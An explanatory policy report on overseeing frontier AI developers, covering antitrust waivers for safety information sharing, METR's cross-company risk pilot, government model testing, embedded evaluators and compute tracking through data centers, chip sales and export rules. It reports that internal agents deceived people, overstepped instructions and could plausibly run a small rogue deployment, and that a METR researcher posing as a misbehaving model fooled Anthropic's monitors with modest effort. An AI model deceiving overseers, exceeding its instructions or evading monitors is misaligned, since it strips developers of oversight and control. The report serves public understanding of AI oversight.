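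As of early December, outsiders cannot tell whether the final defense package includes the exemption. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to release the package within days. The separate bill has been with the Senate Judiciary Committee since July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

### OpenAI's position and the subscribers' lawsuit

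Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow one, and published an essay on September 12 calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared this work to airlines helping each other with safety.

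Lehane is probably right about jailbreaks, test methods and accident reports, since airlines can exchange safety information without agreeing to fly fewer planes. The comparison with airlines is much weaker for an agreement to slow AI development, which would restrict what the companies sell.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had quickly embraced Amodei's essay. Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a deal, because competitors can reach the same opinion independently. The subscribers would need to show that the companies had committed to act together.

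The lawsuit nevertheless shows why government reassurance might not be enough for company lawyers. Even if the Justice Department promises not to sue, customers could still do so. The Banks-Schiff bill would give companies a defence against such lawsuits, but not if they had agreed to a slowdown through public statements without first notifying the department.

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that the largest developers would use an exemption to protect themselves from competition. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The objection is strongest against joint delays, which could give a leading company relief from competition. It is weaker against sharing jailbreaks,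 especially if small developers can receive them too. Congress could pass the information-sharing half of the bill without the other half.

### Lessons from cybersecurity and banking

Congress has protected information sharing between competitors before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical signs of an attack, and ways to defend against it, without violating antitrust law. Congress passed it 20 months after the agencies' 2014 statement because, according to Just Security, that statement had left too much uncertainty. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets banks and other financial institutions tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism.

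| | Cybersecurity law of 2015 | Section 314(b) | Banks-Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Signs of cyberattacks and defensive measures | Suspected money laundering or terrorist financing | Six AI security risks |
| Main condition | Remove personal information unrelated to the threat | Register with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, and check that the recipient has too | Good faith and an exclusive security purpose |
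| Protection | Antitrust and other lawsuits over the sharing | Lawsuits under federal law, state law or contracts | Antitrust claims only |
| Status | Expires December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it | In force | Not yet law |

The bill's protection is the narrowest of the three. A developer that shared a customer's details with a rival could still face a privacy or contract claim. The 2015 law may already help with some AI threats, such as hackers trying to steal a model's weights, but it wasn't written to cover a discovery that a model can help design a virus.

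Evidence that the 2015 law worked is mixed. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says the law has successfully enabled sharing for a decade but gives no figures. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations want Congress to keep a provision in the House's defense bill that would extend the law through 2035. Their support suggests that companies value the law's protection from lawsuits, but most companies would welcome that protection whether or not they shared much.

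In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators passing through the government's automated sharing system had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. The drop shows that legal protection alone isn't enough to keep a sharing channel in heavy use. The law may not have failed, though, because companies can also share privately or through industry groups, and a few good warnings may be more useful than millions of outdated network addresses.

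A bank employee who wants to ask another bank about a suspicious transfer can check a list to see whether that bank has registered to share information. If it has, the two banks can discuss the customer, and each decides for itself whether to keep the account. AI developers could use a similar list to find out whom they may contact about a suspected copying campaign, without negotiating a new agreement each time.

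Even so, FinCEN had to clarify what section 314(b) allowed in 2009 and again in 2020, almost two decades after Congress passed it. In the later guidance, FinCEN told banks they could share a suspicion without identifying specific criminal proceeds. Sharing also remains voluntary, so a bank can register and contribute nothing. It is hard to measure how much crime the arrangement has prevented, because a bank that refuses a suspicious customer seldom learns what the customer would have done.

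## Outside testing and review of developers

When developers warn each other about dangers, each still chooses what to disclose. An outside body can instead make a separate agreement with each developer, read records that rivals would not show one another, and look for problems the developers share. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

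### METR's review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models wrote while working. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then released a common public report in May.

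METR concluded that between February 16 and March 16, 2026, agents inside the companies plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

To reach this conclusion, METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence. For means, METR used six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. For motive, it studied cases of agents deceiving people or overstepping their instructions, some of which companies had reported to it privately. METR could check whether other companies had seen the same behavior, which a developer that saw only one case might take for a quirk of its own model.

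To assess opportunity, METR relied partly on what companies told it about their monitoring and partly on a test inside Anthropic. A METR researcher spent three weeks there acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not read the researcher's notes, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and a monitor could read it, so METR judged that the same tricks would be much harder for those models.

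METR assessed whole companies and did not tie its review to any model's release. A test tied to a release would have missed the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI kept that model for internal use.

### What the companies could withhold

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

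The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgment was subjective, that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and that it did not disclose the removal of some interesting supporting details. At the top of the report, METR states that the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

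METR could make that statement because it had seen the material before the companies removed it. Earlier, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, Anthropic supplied the unredacted version so that METR could judge the redactions too.

A later case makes METR's assurance more credible, because it shows that METR is evidently willing to tell readers when it thinks a redaction matters. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk.

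Letting companies withdraw was a bigger concession. Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave for any reason and METR would not tell the public. If two more companies had joined and then left because their results were embarrassing, readers would still have seen only the same four names. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could publish that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete, but a company in the pilot could have prevented a similar disclosure by leaving before it gave its approval.

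METR also names Amazon on its website as a past partner in piloting such assessments, but doesn't explain why Amazon is missing from the May report. Amazon may have taken part in a separate project, but if companies can leave without announcing it, outsiders have no good way to tell.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. For example, it reported that their monitoring varied in quality, but this would not help a customer choose the company with the best monitoring or a regulator decide which one to inspect first. The public report is much more useful for judging whether the industry has a problem than for identifying which companies have it. METR knows more about individual companies, but it agreed to confidentiality to get that information.

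METR says it made these concessions because it needs good relations with developers, the same reason it later gave in the Hugging Face investigation. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" but stands by its conclusions. The concessions were probably reasonable for a first attempt, since METR could not compel anyone to take part. They would be harder to defend in a permanent system, because the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to leave.

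METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. As of December 5, its website had no second cross-company report. METR's *Updates* list, which runs to November 5, includes a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring and several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but nothing that covers several companies. The list is weak evidence that there was no second exercise, because METR left the first Frontier Risk Report off it too. METR published that report about nine weeks after the assessment period ended, so a second review could be under way and not appear until 2027.

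The November assessment of Anthropic shows that METR can learn more by spending longer at one company. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models Anthropic had finished training between July and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An observer with access only to released models would have missed part of this. But METR cannot tell from Anthropic's records whether Google or Meta has sped up too.

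### Government testing in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models from several developers for the government. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk reports that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements date from August 2024 and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

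NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI test models before and after release and do joint research with their developers. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

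Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. If an ordinary version refuses to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, the tester learns that the safeguards worked but not how much help the model could otherwise give. Testing a version without safeguards better shows what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the model's weights.

CAISI's agreements and METR's pilot cover different sets of companies. The May announcement does not mention Meta, which took part in the pilot, while Microsoft and xAI were not among METR's four. The two bodies also look for different things, so neither could replace the other even if every developer cooperated. CAISI concentrates on abilities that affect national security, such as hacking, whereas METR also studied how companies used and monitored their own agents.

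The figure of 40 evaluations gives little idea of how thorough they were. NIST did not list the models or say how many people work at CAISI, and one evaluation could be a brief check or months of work. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argued in February 2025 that governments would struggle to build enough testing capacity themselves. Scale had a commercial interest in this argument because it had just been chosen to help with the testing, but evaluators are in short supply. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had told Business Insider that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers.

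CAISI's agreements also give it no power to stop a release. In NIST's words, they lead to voluntary improvements. The Decoder describes an earlier proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that would require tests in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under the proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

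Britain's AI Security Institute has the same difficulty because it also tests models under voluntary agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that the institute helps to fund METR. This gives the institute another way to learn about developers, though a grant does not entitle it to see what METR learns in confidence.

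Secrecy limits what the public gains from government tests. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that all the US bodies that test frontier models belong to the executive branch and that their evaluations are classified. It worries that a developer might build a hidden loyalty into its model, favoring the officials whose contracts it wants, and that those officials would have no reason to look for it. There is no sign that this has happened, but if it did, the public would be unlikely to learn of it from classified tests run by the same officials.

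### A joint test and the network of institutes

Governments can also test models together. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This was the first evaluation the US institute had published.

The institutes compared the model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* summarises the results:

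- In biology, the model scored below human experts on research questions, but sometimes above them when it could use specialist software.
- In hacking, it completed 90% of the tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level.
- When testers used jailbreaks, it gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

The scores are far out of date, but the test shows that governments can publish direct comparisons between developers, which METR avoided. Publishing one was easier for the institutes because the two OpenAI models were already public. Companies would probably resist a comparison of unreleased models because it would reveal each company's progress.

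The United States and Britain also belonged to a wider network of institutes, which had ten member countries in February 2025, including Canada, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Under Scale's arrangement with the US institute, a developer could take a test once and share the result with the whole network, which would save each country from repeating the work. But sharing was optional, so a developer could keep a bad result to itself.

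Exchanging test methods avoids part of this problem. An institute that has the questions and scoring rules can run the test itself on any model it can access, and compare its results with another country's. It still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

### From one-time tests to evaluators inside the company

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators who test a model before its release often have little time as well as restricted access. Even well-run tests leave large gaps in what evaluators know. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to design tests whose results are informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that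 results become less reliable when evaluators test groups of agents rather than one model.

On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process and finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

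The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29 also calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator. But the accord names no common auditor and sets no single method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore had to negotiate its own terms.

The main dispute was over publication. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, despite public promises of editorial independence. Anthropic replied that the claim did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text.

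Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction but cannot reveal what was removed.

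Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic says it may relax these terms after the review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models might covertly work against their developers. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce is spending six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

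| | METR's pilot | CAISI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Four | Five, as of May 2026 | One | One |
| Access | Internal models and answers to questions | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Offices, staff and most internal systems | Models, records and staff relevant to each project |
| Duration | Assessment period of four weeks | Separate tests | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
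| Publication | METR decides, but companies can redact or leave | Some work is classified | METR decides, but Anthropic can redact | Varies; OpenAI can redact |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to some of its staff. None is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators. This criticism seems right, although the projects may well satisfy the looser White House accord.

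Apollo and Transluce are also limited in what they can publish. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitor, Apollo would need a log or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing this. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish any of its results about internal-only models, even though outsiders know least about those models.

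Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, colleagues who believe the two employees will probably tell evaluators less.

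### Independence, staff and comparison between companies

An evaluator that spends months inside a company can follow a model from training into internal use and ask why staff ignored a warning. Such an evaluator might have taken the May and June warnings inside OpenAI more seriously, or at least had the chance to.

However, evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share the staff's assumptions. Payment from the company can further weaken their independence. METR takes no payment from developers, though it accepts free use of their models. But Anthropic will pay Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, for its work as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that evaluators have called for a ban on such commercial ties in an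 open letter. Anthropic's criteria, as described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, require that an evaluator not depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how Faculty meets them when Anthropic pays it and is in business with its owner.

There may also be too few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". With employee-level access, they would have more documents than they could read, and would miss problems in the areas they never reached. Krell still prefers six evaluators to none. Their reports will be more useful if the evaluators list the areas they examined, so that readers don't take a lack of findings elsewhere as reassurance.

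Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei wants governments to require other developers to accept embedded evaluators, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes among five principles for legislation. A legal duty would stop a company from ending the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, but it would not settle who chooses the evaluators or what they may publish.

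Embedded evaluators may also make it harder to compare developers. Companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets from one laboratory to another. In the October talks, they discussed preventing people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR already keeps its team at Anthropic separate, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

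These precautions are sensible because an evaluator that held several developers' secrets would attract hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But the precautions could also prevent a team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI from learning that they had both noticed the same odd behaviour. METR's pilot gave it less access to each company, but let it compare what it learned from all four.

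## Records of chips, computing power and data centers

Evaluators can work inside a developer only while the developer lets them. But training a frontier model requires chips, buildings and electricity, and other people keep records of all three without needing the developer's permission. Chip makers report revenue to investors, builders apply for permits, and satellites photograph the sites.

### Estimating a data center's capacity from outside

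Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, uses these records to estimate the capacity of large AI data centers. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite searches. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

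Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling equipment is a clue to how much computing it can do. Epoch's researchers count the cooling units and fans, then estimate their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit document.

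The researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing the power for computing equipment by the power each chip draws, typically multiplied by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and its supporting equipment. A building with 174 megawatts for computing equipment, filled with chips that draw 1,000 watts each, would therefore hold 174,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.74) = 100,000 chips. The researchers often don't know the type of chip, so they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

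Epoch's analysis suggests that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The building in the example could then hold between 71,000 and 140,000 chips. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

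Other records can catch some of these errors. Air quality permits list a site's backup generators, whose capacity often matches its peak power demand, though less reliably at the largest sites. For OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six sources, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Satellite images show what a company has built, which may differ from the plans in its permits. Drones with thermal cameras can help establish whether the site is running.

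Epoch estimates that on December 3, 2026, its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch has concentrated its search on the United States, and many of the missing sites are in other countries or are smaller than 100 megawatts. If a government looking for a secret project found no sign of it in the database, that would be weak evidence that the project did not exist.

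Outsiders also struggle to check one tracker against another. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch found that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Epoch publishes its methods, but not detailed instructions for analysing the satellite images.

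### From chip sales to developers

The number of chips can also be estimated from company accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, and Epoch AI divides this by estimated chip prices. Epoch estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the figures at 4 million and 3 million, excluding China. Epoch's Blackwell estimate was about 15% below his, which is quite accurate for a method that relies on press reports of prices. The Hopper comparison is a weaker test because Epoch had already used Huang's statement to choose its price range. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch relies on other analysts' estimates.

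The next step is to work out who owns the chips. Nvidia's reports to investors help because they give the share of its revenue that comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rule on cloud customers could therefore reach much of the world's capacity through a few companies.

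It is harder to find out who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, and the rental terms for a particular data center are often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used in December 2025, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% confidence interval |
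|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The interval for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The estimate for OpenAI draws on the electrical capacity the company disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so it depends partly on OpenAI's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* says there is "some guesswork involved" in these figures. The estimates also leave out Chinese developers.

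Developers' own publications don't fill many of these gaps. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found that for at least 40% of top models, there was no sign of which hardware the developers had used.

### Estimating the size of a training run

An observer who knows roughly how many chips a developer has can estimate the compute in a training run:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

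The third term is needed because chips spend some of their time waiting for data, often from each other. Suppose that a developer uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% of that peak for 90 days. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so the total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The next table varies the inputs. The range for the number of chips uses Epoch's factor of 1.4, while the other two ranges are illustrative.

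| What changes | Range of the input | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 71,000 to 140,000 | 2.2 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of peak | 30% to 50% | 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Duration | 60 to 120 days | 2.1 to 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| All three together | Lowest to highest | 1.1 to 7.3 × 10²⁶ |

The peak is uncertain too, because a chip performs more operations per second when it uses less precise numbers. Epoch puts the H100's peak at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice the value in the example.

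Every total in the table exceeds 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law, but the calculation assumes that every chip was used for a single training run. Epoch reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between R&D and serving users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If only a fifth of the 100,000 chips were used for the run, the original estimate would fall to 6.2 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

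Satellite images and sales figures are therefore better at ruling out a large training run than at proving one. At the same 40% of peak, a site with 1,000 of these chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A site with 100,000 could reach that total in 29 days, but its chips might have been used the whole time to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model.

### A training run divided among four providers

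A cloud firm has much better information than satellite images provide because it bills the customer for each chip and hour. But suppose the developer in the example divides its training run equally among four cloud firms. Each firm provides about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold of 10²⁶, although the whole run is about three times the threshold. Even if all four firms kept perfect records, none would see a customer exceed the threshold.

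The developer could use 25,000 chips at each firm for 90 days. This requires training one model across distant sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in such distributed training to let many data centers act as one. Or the developer could use 100,000 chips at one firm for 22.5 days, then copy the partly trained model to the next firm and continue there. This would require four firms with enough chips but no new training method.

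Developers commonly rent from several firms, usually for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. An honest developer would add up the four amounts itself, since California's threshold applies to the total used for the model, not to each provider's share. The cloud records matter when a regulator wants to check that total or when the developer hasn't reported one.

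A lower threshold would make splitting harder. With the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, for example, each of the four firms' shares would be far over the limit, and the developer would have to divide the run among 32 firms to keep every share below it. But a lower threshold would also apply to many more ordinary customers.

Alternatively, the firms could use cryptography to add the four totals together without revealing their individual figures. The sum would be useful only if the firms knew that the four accounts belonged to the same developer. A developer could open the accounts through four subsidiaries with different names, so cloud firms would have to find out who owns their customers.

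### US rules on reporting compute and identifying customers

The US government first tried to collect this information directly from developers and cloud firms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also called for owners to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, the peak speed of the 100,000 chips in the example.

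In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made such reports quarterly. A separate proposal would have required US cloud firms to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained certain large models. Together, the rules would have given officials developers' statements and some cloud records to compare them with. The Biden administration finalized neither rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

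A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued another rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, and to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also advised cloud firms, in some cases, to ask whether a customer intended to export its model. The Bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

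Chinese companies that could not buy the best US chips could rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips. A 2023 rule prohibited exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly mention renting out computing power.

The Bureau began asking for more information about renters in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions for exporters, which include describing how the buyer checks its customers and naming any intended remote users in certain countries.

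The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, goes much further. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of chip capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 chips.

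Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out what suppliers and data centers now need to know:

- who owns each customer, directly or indirectly, and where its ultimate parent company is based
- whether a customer from an unrestricted country is training models for a restricted company or supplying models to one
- how much computing power restricted companies receive in total across linked data centers
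- whether any of this changes after the chips arrive

If a data center won't provide this information, the Bureau will presume that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives suppliers a legal reason to treat silence as a bad sign, as Grossman expected buyers to do.

The low threshold also makes it harder to divide a training run among data centers. To rent 100,000 H100s without exceeding the threshold anywhere, a Chinese developer would need at least 134 separate data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers count as linked if they are networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Spreading a training run over all 134 might make them count as linked, although an operator that saw only its own 750 chips might not know about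 the others.

But the rule was written to enforce export controls, so it does little to monitor frontier AI in general. It applies according to who owns the customer, regardless of how dangerous the model might be. A French developer working for itself could rent a million chips without reaching the threshold. Most of the new records also stay with suppliers and data centers. The government sees them mainly through licence applications and monthly reports on chips supplied to US-based companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review, the monthly reports include the parties, their parent companies, the final destination, the product and the quantity.

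The rule might not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau previously told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. The Bureau also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. The Bureau now maintains that some of these rentals have needed a licence since 2023. Data centers that already served restricted companies have until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to tell how well the checks work.

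### Tracking where chips are

Sales records and customer checks are much less useful if smugglers move the chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options: inspections, written statements from the companies, and location signals from the chips.

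The time a chip takes to reply to a message can show how far away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply would prove much less, because the network might be busy. Each chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

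The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia neither put this in writing nor confirmed it afterwards, so the claim rests on Foster's word. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) adds that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found that location signals were the cheapest option.

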